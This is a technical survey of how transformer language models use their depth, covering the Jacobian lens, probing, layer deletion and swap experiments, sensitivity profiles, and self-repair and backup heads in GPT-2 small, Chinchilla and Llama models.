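A calculation in Opus 4.5 also followed the expected order. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens ranked 21 first at around 71% of the depth, then 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the same depths mattered for the result.

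Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, while scores for judging sentiment or extracting an answer from a passage barely changed. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the text held the intermediate results instead.

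These experiments support the claim that certain directions in the middle layers carry intermediate results that later components use. They don't show that every component in those layers has this function. The lens directions active at any one time accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in the stream, and the model also did its other processing in the same layers.

Gurnee and colleagues used only the model's weights to pick the 1% of attention heads in the middle band that copy lens directions most strongly and faithfully. They then added a concept to the residual stream and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Ablating the chosen heads cut the rate at which the model named the concept from 54% to 9%. Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers didn't reduce the rate, so depth alone couldn't have identified the heads that mattered.

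The band also limits the inference because it is wide, covering 54% of the network. Suppose one function occurs only inside the band, and a rival function is equally common at all depths. Learning that a component is in the band then multiplies the odds of the first function by 1/0.54, or about 1.9, which is weak evidence. If the band is real, finding the component outside it would be far more informative, because that would rule out the first function.

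### Outside tests of the Jacobian lens

In a public review that Anthropic requested, an outside researcher found the swap experiments compelling evidence that models store intermediate results in a consistent form. The reviewer considered the lens one rough way to read these results, one that will miss some concepts and produce some false positives. Most of the lens's measured advantage over the logit lens came from including effects on later tokens, and a version restricted to the current token was only slightly better.

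The review also considered a simpler explanation for the swaps, that "France" and "Paris" might share a general direction for French things, so that swapping the country partly swaps the capital. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. But when the reviewer's team reproduced the work on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some prompts.

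The reviewer's most important point for inferring function is that the lens finds variables, not algorithms. It can show that 21 is in the residual stream at 71% of the model's depth, but not how the model added 4 and 17 or which earlier layers did the addition.

In a small replication on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens performed poorly against the logit lens. The test compared how highly each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict, across 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at none of the 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at one of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where the two were almost tied. It also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which it should be good at.

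This result has limits. The replication fitted the lens on 30 text sequences and then on 150, while Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts. Leaving out the first tokens of each sequence during fitting improved the lens's early-layer ranks about twentyfold, so the outcome depends heavily on details of the procedure, although the logit lens still did better. The logit lens also works better on GPT-2 than on many other models. Most importantly, nobody checked whether the Jacobian lens revealed unspoken intermediate steps, which is its main purpose. The replication is a reason to test the lens on each new model before trusting it, but it is weak evidence about the results on Claude.

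### Information that is present and information that is used

Probes are another common way to map a network by depth. Researchers train one probe per layer to predict a property, plot the accuracies and look for the peak. The position of the peak depends partly on the probe, so it may not be where the model computes the property.

Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each probe with a control, a probe of the same kind trained on random labels. The difference in accuracy, which they call selectivity, shows how much of the score reflects the property rather than the probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels. Suppose a probe scores 0.92 at layer 10 and 0.90 at layer 20, and its control scores 0.80 and 0.60. Accuracy is higher at layer 10, but selectivity is higher at layer 20 (0.30 versus 0.12). Another problem is that a powerful nonlinear probe may compute the property itself from simpler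 information in the vector.

Amnesic probing tests whether the model uses what a probe has found. If the probe reads a property along a direction w, researchers subtract that direction from the vector and let the model continue:

h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) · w

In the two-dimensional example, a probe at layer 3 would find the answer along w = (0, 1). Removing that direction leaves (0, 0), and the answer's logit drops to 0, so the model was using the information. Barez and colleagues warn that the result is harder to interpret when removing a direction changes nothing, because the model may have a second copy of the information or another way to compute the answer.

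A model may also use a piece of information for some tasks but not others, as Gurnee and colleagues showed with eight short passages in different languages. They asked the model to name the language, to answer a question that depended on it, to continue the passage, or to say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The name of the language was about equally readable in all four cases, so the readouts alone couldn't show which tasks depended on it. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model, it said that the passage was in French, and when asked for an author who wrote in the language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence.

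The lens also missed information that the model was using. When the model continued text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines at about the right place, which requires some record of the length, but the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared when Gurnee and colleagues asked how many characters a line had. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties then changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 but did not affect where it broke its lines. A blank readout at some layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer has no access to the information.

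### Detecting wrong answers at different depths

For some purposes, information only needs to be present in a layer. A monitor that flags wrong answers needs a layer where right and wrong answers look different, whether or not the model uses the difference.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) measures how much the choice of layer matters for such a detector. The detector runs Llama-3.1-8B on a question with each of several candidate answers, then picks the candidate that produces internal states most like those of a correct answer. One part tracks how the residual stream changes from each layer to the next. Two other parts read the stream's direction at selected layers, one coarsely and one in detail. The paper retrains the detector several times on one set of science questions, varying only the layers that these two parts read.

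| Layers read | Average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| None (changes between layers only) | 63.1 |
| Early third | 63.7 |
| Middle third | 75.6 |
| Late third | 69.5 |
| All 32 layers | 74.0 |

Reading the early third of the layers added 0.6 points, and reading the middle third added 12.5. Reading six layers from the middle also did better than reading all 32. The researchers had expected a pattern like this because earlier work had described early layers as grouping tokens by surface form and late layers as preparing the next token, which is similar to the four-stage account of depth. Based on that work, they had chosen a window of middle-to-late layers in advance. The window did well, but it scored 3.0 points less than the middle third.

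So depth was a useful guide to which layers to read. But the experiment didn't change anything inside Llama, so it can't show that the middle layers determine whether an answer is correct. They may just hold the relevant information in a form that a small classifier can easily extract. The best depth also depended on the task. On benchmarks of factual errors, reading all the layers gave an average accuracy of 63.7%, against 61.3% for the middle third. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 64.4% to 72.0%. This suggests that layers outside the middle third also carry some of the signal of correctness.

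## Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

If a layer's depth indicates its function, disrupting layers at the same relative depth should have similar effects in models that different groups trained on different data. Experiments on whole layers mostly support this, and they are the best evidence for inferring function from location. These experiments keep the weights fixed and change only which layers run and in what order.

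### Removing and reordering single layers

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) tested what happens when a model skips one layer or runs two neighbouring layers in reverse order. The 2025 revision covers 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token.

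The ends of the network were much more fragile. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions and left the model's probability spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia but hardly mattered in GPT-2. Models with more layers tolerated the interventions better, which isn't surprising, since a single layer is one of 12 in GPT-2 small but one of 48 in GPT-2 XL.

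Swaps of middle layers did less harm than deletions, and a little algebra shows why. Let g₁(h) be what the first of two neighbouring layers adds to the stream h, and g₂ the same for the second. In the normal order, the two layers produce:

h + g₁(h) + g₂(h + g₁(h))

Let δ₁₂ be the change in the second layer's output that comes from the first layer having run:

δ₁₂ = g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h)

Let δ₂₁ be the same quantity with the two layers' roles reversed. Deleting the first layer removes g₁(h) + δ₁₂. Swapping the layers keeps both of their basic contributions and changes the result only by δ₁₂ − δ₂₁.

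A layer's output depends heavily on the layer before it, so swapping two neighbouring layers can change a lot inside a model even when its top prediction stays the same. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured δ₁₂ directly in seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families. At the earliest available checkpoint, its average size was 30–43% of what the second layer wrote. By the end of training, it was 52–80%.

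Kim and Lim also isolated the computation that appears only when several layers run together, by taking the result of running all the layers in a group and subtracting everything that smaller subsets of the group can explain. In Pythia 6.9B, the part that needs all six of six neighbouring layers grew during training from 2% to 140% of the size of the last layer's output. The figure can exceed 100% because the calculation adds and subtracts 32 versions of the last layer's output, each computed with a different subset of the other five layers present. For comparison, 32 unrelated vectors of equal length would typically add up to almost six times that length. Some of the growth may therefore come from trained layers behaving erratically when several earlier layers in the group are missing.

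The joint part does affect the model's predictions, though. In all 35 comparisons, subtracting it from the stream hurt predictions more than subtracting a random vector of the same length. A random vector is a weak comparison, since subtracting any direction the model uses would probably do more damage. But the result still reveals a limitation of single-layer deletion, which can't show that a function belongs to six layers jointly.

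Lad and colleagues also checked whether moving a layer changes its output. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, the output of most components stayed roughly the same. In the first half of the network, when an MLP moved one place earlier, its output was even closer to the usual output of the layer it replaced. In the second half, the MLPs still produced close to their usual output, which had little in common with their neighbours' output. This suggests that a late MLP's function comes mainly from its weights, and that it would do much the same thing at a slightly different depth. But moving a layer one place changes its input very little, so the test doesn't show what would happen over a longer distance.

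### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that language models process text in four stages, which appear in the same order in every model family they tested. The evidence differs by stage, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

The first stage is **detokenization**, in which early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, such as "R" and "alph" into "Ralph". Attention in these layers goes disproportionately to the previous five tokens, and attention outputs are large relative to MLP outputs. Lad and colleagues also cite earlier work that found neurons responding to specific short sequences of tokens. Csordás and colleagues object that the share of attention to the last five tokens may fall in later layers only because those layers draw on a broader set of tokens. The fragility of the first layer is also weak evidence for detokenization, because every later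 layer depends on the first one, so deleting it would be disastrous whatever it did. Lad and colleagues treat it more as an extension of the embedding than as a normal layer.

During **feature engineering**, the model computes what the words mean in context. A probe's accuracy at detecting whether a word has the same sense in two sentences rises until about the middle of the network and then falls. The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction over the same layers, although it would also show this if it decoded those layers poorly.

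**Prediction ensembling** starts around the halfway point, where the model begins to turn these features into candidates for the next token. Lad and colleagues found that "prediction neurons", whose output raises the logits of a recognizable set of tokens, such as words ending in "-ing", become common in the second half. They suggest that many of these neurons contribute to the same prediction, which would explain why the model can lose one layer of them and still predict the same token.

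In the last few layers, during **residual sharpening**, the model removes leftover features and makes its prediction more definite. Suppression neurons, which lower the logits of a set of tokens, outnumber prediction neurons here. MLP outputs are also largest in these layers, and the logit lens distribution becomes more concentrated.

The neuron counts share a weakness with direct logit attribution. Lad and colleagues classify a neuron by multiplying its output vector by the unembedding, so they miss neurons that promote or suppress tokens through later layers. Some of the rise in prediction neurons could therefore come from this method.

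The repetition test is more convincing because it changes the computation. Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice, so that a model would run, for example, layers 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9. If late layers sharpen the prediction, running them again should sharpen it further. Repeating blocks in the second half of the model made the final distribution more concentrated than in the unmodified model, and more concentrated than repeating early blocks did. Repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved some benchmark scores. The result fits sharpening well, but it doesn't show that suppression neurons are responsible. Running prediction neurons twice could also widen the gap between the top token and the rest.

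Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that several stages can occur in the same layer. The stages are also averages over many tokens, and a model may process a particular token differently. Lad and colleagues did not work out why the models differ from one another.

### The current token and later tokens

A layer can affect the token the model is about to predict, the tokens after that, or both. Csordás and colleagues separated these effects in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school maths problems. They picked a position in the text and skipped one layer at every position up to that point. Then they measured how much each later layer's contribution changed at the remaining positions, relative to the contribution's normal size.

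Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed the processing of later tokens, while skipping one in the second half had almost no effect on them, apart from a few layers near the top. But the late layers affected the output for the current token about as much as the early ones did. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and doesn't produce intermediate results for later use.

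Part of this pattern follows from the order of layers alone. A change can reach later positions only through attention in higher layers, so its effect on later tokens must fall to zero by the top of any transformer. The order of layers doesn't require the sharp drop near the middle, where about 40 layers of attention remain, so that drop is a property of the trained model.

Several other measurements change at about the same depth. In most of the first half, a layer's output tends to point against the residual stream, which suggests that the layer erases old information. From the middle onward, the output tends to point in the same direction as the stream and strengthen the information already there. Each output also becomes smaller relative to the stream, except in the last few layers.

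The largest Qwen 3 model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, was different. Its early layers seemed to work independently and leave their results in the residual stream until about layer 40, where the model began to combine information across positions, with a single layer moving most of it. A researcher who expected this model to combine information from earlier tokens in its early layers would have searched the wrong layers.

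### Harder problems

If a model solved harder problems with longer chains of steps, deeper layers should matter more on those problems. To test this, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e on later tokens:

depth score = Σ ℓ · e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ

The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of hops in a multi-hop question. The test used 20 examples per level, so it could have missed a small shift.

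Other work has found that the depth a model uses does vary with difficulty. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that models used more layers to combine information across tokens as chains of relations grew longer. The effect was clearest in GPT-2 and Pythia models that researchers had fine-tuned on the task without trying to preserve their general language ability. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that on multiple-choice questions, models favour the valid option letters in early layers and choose between them in later ones.

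The results disagree partly because they measure different things. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* uses the tuned lens, which shows when an answer becomes predictable, whereas the depth score measures the effects of skipping layers. An easy answer could become predictable early while the same layers still affect the output. How a model uses its depth also depends on training. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, the models used more depth for later steps, but fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on arithmetic made little difference. A fixed depth of processing therefore seems to be a result of pretraining.

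### Relative depth in shallow and deep models

Csordás and colleagues also compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 28 layers and one with 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers between the two models, they trained a linear map to predict the deeper model's stream from the shallower model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. Layer 14 of 28, for example, corresponded roughly to layer 24 of 48.

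This supports the idea of regular stages. If layers halfway through both models do similar things, findings about the middle of one model are some guide to the middle of the other. The absolute layer number is a poor guide to what a layer does, because layer 24 is near the end of the small model and halfway through the large one.

The same result suggests that the deeper model stretches the same process over more layers and takes smaller steps, rather than using the extra layers for new functions. If it did everything the shallower model does and then used its 20 extra layers for something new, its first 28 layers should match the shallower model's one by one and its last 20 should be hard to predict, but the result doesn't show this pattern. Smaller steps would also help explain why deep models tolerate the loss of a layer so well. Csordás and colleagues confirmed across 132 base models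 that deeper models perform better, but better performance doesn't require a new kind of step.

The test covered only this one pair of models, both from the same developer. A linear map also compares what the streams contain, not how the layers produced it. Two layers could hold similar information and still use it quite differently.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define effective depth as the point where a model switches from building features to refining its prediction, and they located it in three ways. One looks for the layer where additions to the stream stop opposing it and start to reinforce it. Another looks for the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum. The last looks for the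 layer where the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 30%. On school maths problems, the results for the base models were as follows, as a percentage of total depth:

| Model | Additions reinforce the stream | Lens divergence halves | Lens overlap passes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 61 | 82 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43 | 86 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65 | 85 | 96 |
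| Qwen2.5-32B | 73 | 91 | 94 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio stays roughly stable as models grow. They also found no clear increase in the ratio for models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, or for competition maths compared with everyday common-sense questions. The choice of measure makes a bigger difference than model size, reasoning training or the type of question. In the 32B model, refinement takes up the last 27% of the network by one measure and the last 6% by another. In a 1.5B model trained on long reasoning, the switch comes at layer 1 of 28 by one measure and at layer 23 by another. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens-based measures are somewhat unstable. Whether a component sits "in the refinement stage" can therefore depend on how the researcher defined the stage.

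### Protein models and the exception of ESM3

Protein language models have a similar architecture, but their tokens are amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) ran the same kinds of test on 26 models from seven families. Some predict the next token, while others fill in masked tokens or gradually turn noise into a sequence. In most families, skipping an early or middle layer changed later computation a lot, while skipping a late one changed it little. This difference was usually greater in larger models. So the pattern doesn't depend on human language or on predicting the next token.

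ESM3, which was trained on the sequences, three-dimensional structures and functions of proteins, is the exception, because skipping layers in its first half had relatively weak effects. Siji and colleagues also used each layer's output to predict how mutations affect a protein. In most large models, these predictions improved mainly in the early and middle layers, but in ESM3 they hardly improved over the first 60% of the depth and got much better after that.

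To find out why, Siji and colleagues gave ESM3 the same proteins either as sequences or as structures. The internal vectors for the two kinds of input were similar over the first 60% of the network, then diverged. Siji and colleagues suggest that ESM3 uses its early layers to bring sequence and structure into a common format and does most of its other work later. No experiment has tested this explanation by changing the alignment in the early layers. It also can't be a general rule for models with both inputs, because DPLM2 learned from sequences and structures too and shows no such shift. This may be because DPLM2 started out as a sequence-only model.

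*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports that swapping layers affects models that make predictions from tables of data considerably more than it affects language models, and argues that the stages fall at different depths in the two kinds of model. The order and position of the stages therefore depend on what a model learned to do, even when the architecture is nearly the same.

### What a sensitivity profile measures

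A sensitivity profile shows how much the output changes when researchers delete each layer in turn. It is easy to read a high value as a sign that the layer does something important, but the value also depends on what happens to the damage afterwards. In a simple model where a disturbance grows at a constant rate r per layer, with n layers still to come:

effect on the output ≈ initial disturbance × (1 + r)ⁿ

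If a disturbance grows by 5% per layer, it is 2.65 times its original size after 20 layers and 1.10 times after two. If two layers cause equally large disturbances, but one has 20 layers after it and the other has two, the earlier one would look 2.4 times as important just because more layers follow it.

Late layers also tend to cause smaller disturbances in the first place. The residual stream gets longer as layers add to it, and each sublayer normalizes the stream before reading it, so the effect of an addition depends on how far it turns the stream. An addition of length 5 at right angles to a stream of length 10 turns it by 27 degrees. The same addition turns a stream of length 100 by only 3 degrees. Layers could learn to compensate by writing larger outputs, but most training penalizes large weights, which discourages this. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) cites normalization as one reason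 deep layers contribute less, and warns that a layer with a small contribution may still be computing something useful.

Real disturbances grow at different rates in different layers. *Later Is Better* (2026) found that errors in a 12-layer image model grew most in the early layers, which adds to the disadvantage of starting early. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found that small disturbances in a language model grew quickly over the first few layers, leveled off in the middle and shrank near the end.

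The size of a change also matters. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) added random noise to the stream of LLaMA-2-7B. Noise at 0.01% of the stream's size grew no matter which layer it entered. At 1%, noise added in an early layer still grew, but later layers absorbed noise added in the middle or near the end. Deleting a layer is usually a larger and less random change, so these figures don't carry over directly. But they show that deleting an early layer could do more damage than deleting a middle one even if every layer's output were equally useful.

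According to *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), some models absorb early disturbances by the middle of the network, while in others the disturbances grow towards the output. Within a model family, this growth was stronger in larger models. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for a missing one, can flatten a profile further. For all these reasons, two models whose layers perform the same functions could have quite different profiles.

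### Tasks and scoring methods

Which layers seem to matter also depends on how the model's answers are scored. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same general-knowledge benchmark in different ways. When they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. Deleting middle and late layers also caused large drops in the score when the model wrote out its answer.

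Which layers mattered most also depended on the task. On a test of common-sense sentence endings, deleting an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, while deleting a middle or late one had almost no effect. Looking up a value in a list of stored pairs depended even more on the first few layers, with losses of up to 80 points. On school maths problems with written-out solutions, Qwen3-8B was most sensitive to deleting layers scattered across the network, including layers 6, 23 and 35, and the worst losses exceeded 50 points.

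Song and colleagues conclude that shallow layers handle knowledge and retrieval and that deeper ones are essential for reasoning. But the reasoning test also requires the model to write far more text, so a late layer that only refines each prediction could look essential for reasoning. Suppose a correct solution takes 200 tokens, and deleting a layer raises the chance of an error that ruins the solution from 0.1% to 1% per token (both figures are invented). The chance of completing the solution without such an error falls from 82% to 13%, while the chance of correctly answering a question that needs only one token falls by less than one percentage point.

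This would also reconcile the result with the one from Llama 3.1 70B. Csordás and colleagues measured the effect of late layers on a fixed text, where a bad prediction for one token doesn't change the tokens that follow. When a model writes its own text, each wrong token becomes part of the input for every later token. A fairer test of the reasoning claim would compare reasoning problems with other writing tasks of the same length.

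The results also depended on the model. In the older LLaMA-1 7B, the lookup task was sensitive to some middle layers as well as the first two. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote out its reasoning on the maths problems, the early and middle layers mattered more than the deep ones.

### Analogies that peak twice

Another common view is that each layer represents something slightly more abstract than the one below. Results from probes on short texts in the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B fit this view quite well. The probes decoded properties of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, best in layers 2 to 7. They decoded relations between two things, such as whether an animal eats a certain food, best in layers 8 to 12, and analogies between two pairs, such as seed to tree and egg to chicken, best in layers 10 to 15.

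In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, both relations and analogies were most readable in layers 12 to 16, became less readable, and peaked again in layers 25 to 33. Qwen-2.5-72B, also with 80 layers, had the same double peak. DeepSeek-V2.5, which sends each token through only some of its MLP weights, did not. The double peaks don't fit the idea that abstraction rises steadily with depth. If it did, each kind of relation should peak once, and analogies should peak after simple relations.

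One possible explanation is that the model processes nearby words first and combines them with the wider text later, which would give it two overlapping hierarchies. When about 100 words of filler followed the objects, probes at the end of the filler could still recover the original relation, most easily at around layer 35, close to the second peak. Those late layers carried a simple fact from the start of the passage, and that fact isn't obviously abstract.

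The analogy results come from only 50 analogies and their variants, and probes can't show whether the model uses the information they detect at either peak. But given the double peak, we can't safely assume that layer 30 is more abstract than layer 15 in models of this size.

The evidence from smaller models for a single abstract stage in the middle layers is also complicated. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, studied patterns such as ABBA, which could appear as "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil". A probe trained on one set of words recognized the pattern in the other set best from the middle layers' outputs. They also scored how strongly layers combine information from several components. The scores peaked clearly in the middle-to-late layers when they counted attention and MLPs together, but rose more gradually when they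 counted MLPs alone. So even for a single property, the profile across layers depends on which components are averaged.

### From a whole layer to one head or neuron

In most of the language models tested, the first layer is indispensable, most middle layers can be removed one at a time with little effect, and late layers matter mainly for the current token. Neurons that directly raise or lower the logits of particular tokens are also more common towards the end. These patterns match more closely across models when layers are compared by relative depth rather than by layer number. They give researchers a reasonable place to start looking for a mechanism, at least in models that resemble the ones already tested.

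Each of these regularities describes the combined effect of everything in a layer, which can be very different from the effect of a typical part. Song and colleagues deleted the attention heads in layer 35 of Qwen3-8B one at a time. Removing certain heads cut accuracy on the maths problems by about 60 percentage points, while removing most of the others had little or no effect. A head picked at random from this layer is therefore probably not critical for the task, even though the layer as a whole is.

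Heads in the same layer can also have opposite effects. In layer 18 of a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on a stronger model's reasoning, removing some heads slightly improved accuracy and removing others lowered it by about 1.5 points. Effects like these can partly cancel when researchers delete the whole layer, so a layer with a small total effect may still contain important heads.

It can be hard to infer a neuron's function from its layer, because even the layer's characteristic type of neuron can be rare. Suppose a late layer has 10,000 neurons, of which 200 suppress tokens and 100 promote them (invented figures). A randomly chosen neuron has only a 2% chance of being one that suppresses tokens, and 97% of the neurons belong to neither type. The layer could still fairly be described as dominated by suppression, because the neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them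 two to one.

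## Redundancy and self-repair after ablation

Suppose that two components each supply a number, and the model's output is the larger of the two:

output = max(a, b), with a = b = 1

Suppose two components set a and b to 1, and the output is an OR function of them, so it is 1 if either input is 1. Ablating the first component sets a to 0, but the output stays at 1 because b is still 1. Ablating only the second also leaves the output at 1, while ablating both takes it to 0. A researcher who tested one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the whole output comes from them.

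So a component with a small ablation effect may do little, or it may do something that another component also does. The same ambiguity affects the whole-layer experiments, where most middle layers look dispensable when researchers delete them one at a time. In the OR example, the second component supplies 1 whether or not the first is working, but in a language model, later components often change their output after an ablation and make up for part of the missing component's effect. Researchers call this self-repair.

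### The indirect-object circuit

The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) explains how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

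They found a circuit, meaning a connected set of components that produces a behaviour, made up of 26 heads. It finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 11, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. The main steps are:

- At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads provide the same information by another route.
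- Four "S-inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the next heads attend less to "John".
- Three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name into the output.
- Two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge, which would limit the training penalty when the model is wrong.

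Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three known name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads in the last three layers were now promoting the right name, and they labelled the eight with the largest direct effect as backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these eight acted much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two mostly copied "John".

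In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with zero ablation and their own set of prompts, on which the logit difference was 2.57 before ablation. Ablating the three name movers lowered it by 0.28 and raised the combined direct contribution of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. If the heads had worked independently, the ratio would have been about 1.

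The MLPs in GPT-2 small showed the same pattern. The model still performed well when Wang and colleagues ablated any one MLP after the first, but it could not do the task when they ablated all of those MLPs at once.

A circuit can match the intact model's behaviour and still be incomplete. A simpler circuit without the backups or the negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore also required that the circuit and the model agree after both lose the same heads. The simpler circuit did much worse than the 26-head circuit on this test when they removed whole classes of heads. But in a targeted search, they found sets of heads whose removal made even the 26-head circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, so the circuit doesn't fully explain how the model responds to ablation.

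### How repair varies with depth

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a larger model, a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and ablated one sublayer at a time. For each sublayer, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the top token with the total change in that logit after the ablation. For most prompts and layers, the total change was smaller than the direct effect, though it should usually be at least as large, since an ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers.

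They named the effect after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one, and they described two simple ways it could arise. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is the ablated component's contribution and f is what later components add:

Erasure: f = −x

Self-repair: f = 0 while x has its usual value u, and f = u otherwise

Setting a component's output to 0 leaves the model's output unchanged under both erasure and self-repair, although the component's role in the intact model is completely different. Under erasure, a later component cancels the contribution before it reaches the output, whereas under self-repair the contribution does reach the output, and a later component replaces it after ablation.

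In Chinchilla, both later attention sublayers and late MLPs compensated for ablations, and the balance between them shifted with depth. After ablations in earlier layers, much of the compensation came from later attention sublayers that increased their contribution. By layer 23, almost all of it came from late MLPs that normally push the top token down and did so less after the ablation. Compensation was also most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit on the direct effect explained 92% of its variance. It was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Early ablations had large total effects but almost no direct effect, and the last layers had few later layers that could compensate.

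Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Chinchilla also has backups and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text instead of one kind of prompt. They define self-repair as the part of the head's direct effect that the ablation fails to remove from the output. If a head contributes 0.5 logits to the correct token and ablating it lowers that token's logit by 0.2, the repair is 0.3. They found repair in many later layers across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

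Some heads in the final layer also showed repair, even where no head or MLP came after them. The remaining step is the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor drops to S′ and everything else in the stream counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × head's direct effect

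If the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the loss disappears although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough because it depends on how they handled extreme values.

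The share of self-repair attributed to normalization also depends on how the repair is measured. If the original logit difference between two names is 4, the same 2% rescaling adds back only 0.08. This may be one reason studies that use logit differences between answers attribute much less of the repair to normalization. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization fixed, the effect of the documented backups still grew by about 80% as much as it had without that constraint.

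Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to small sets of neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's effect, and do so less when that head is ablated. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP often restored 10% of one head's direct effect. In the smaller Pythia-160M, these neurons differed between prompts, and no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. They concluded that repair probably has no single explanation.

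### Dormant backups

Two studies from 2026 disagree about what a compensating component does before the damage. Gong and colleagues treat backups as mostly dormant components that become important when others fail, and they propose a way to find them. A researcher supplies a set S of primary components, such as the three name movers. For every other component u, the method measures how much ablating u changes the logits z, once with S intact and once with S already ablated:

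δ(u) = z(nothing ablated) − z(u ablated)

δ(u|S) = z(S ablated) − z(S and u ablated)

score(u) = E(δ(u|S)) − E(δ(u))

E measures how much a component's effect changes when S is ablated. It is the variance of that change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. A backup scores high because its effect grows when S is ablated. An irrelevant component scores zero, and so does an important one whose effect stays the same.

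Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of the intact model can fail to identify a backup. Their example has a backup b and an irrelevant component n, both with an activation of 1, and a signal q that is 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its removal:

logits = base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

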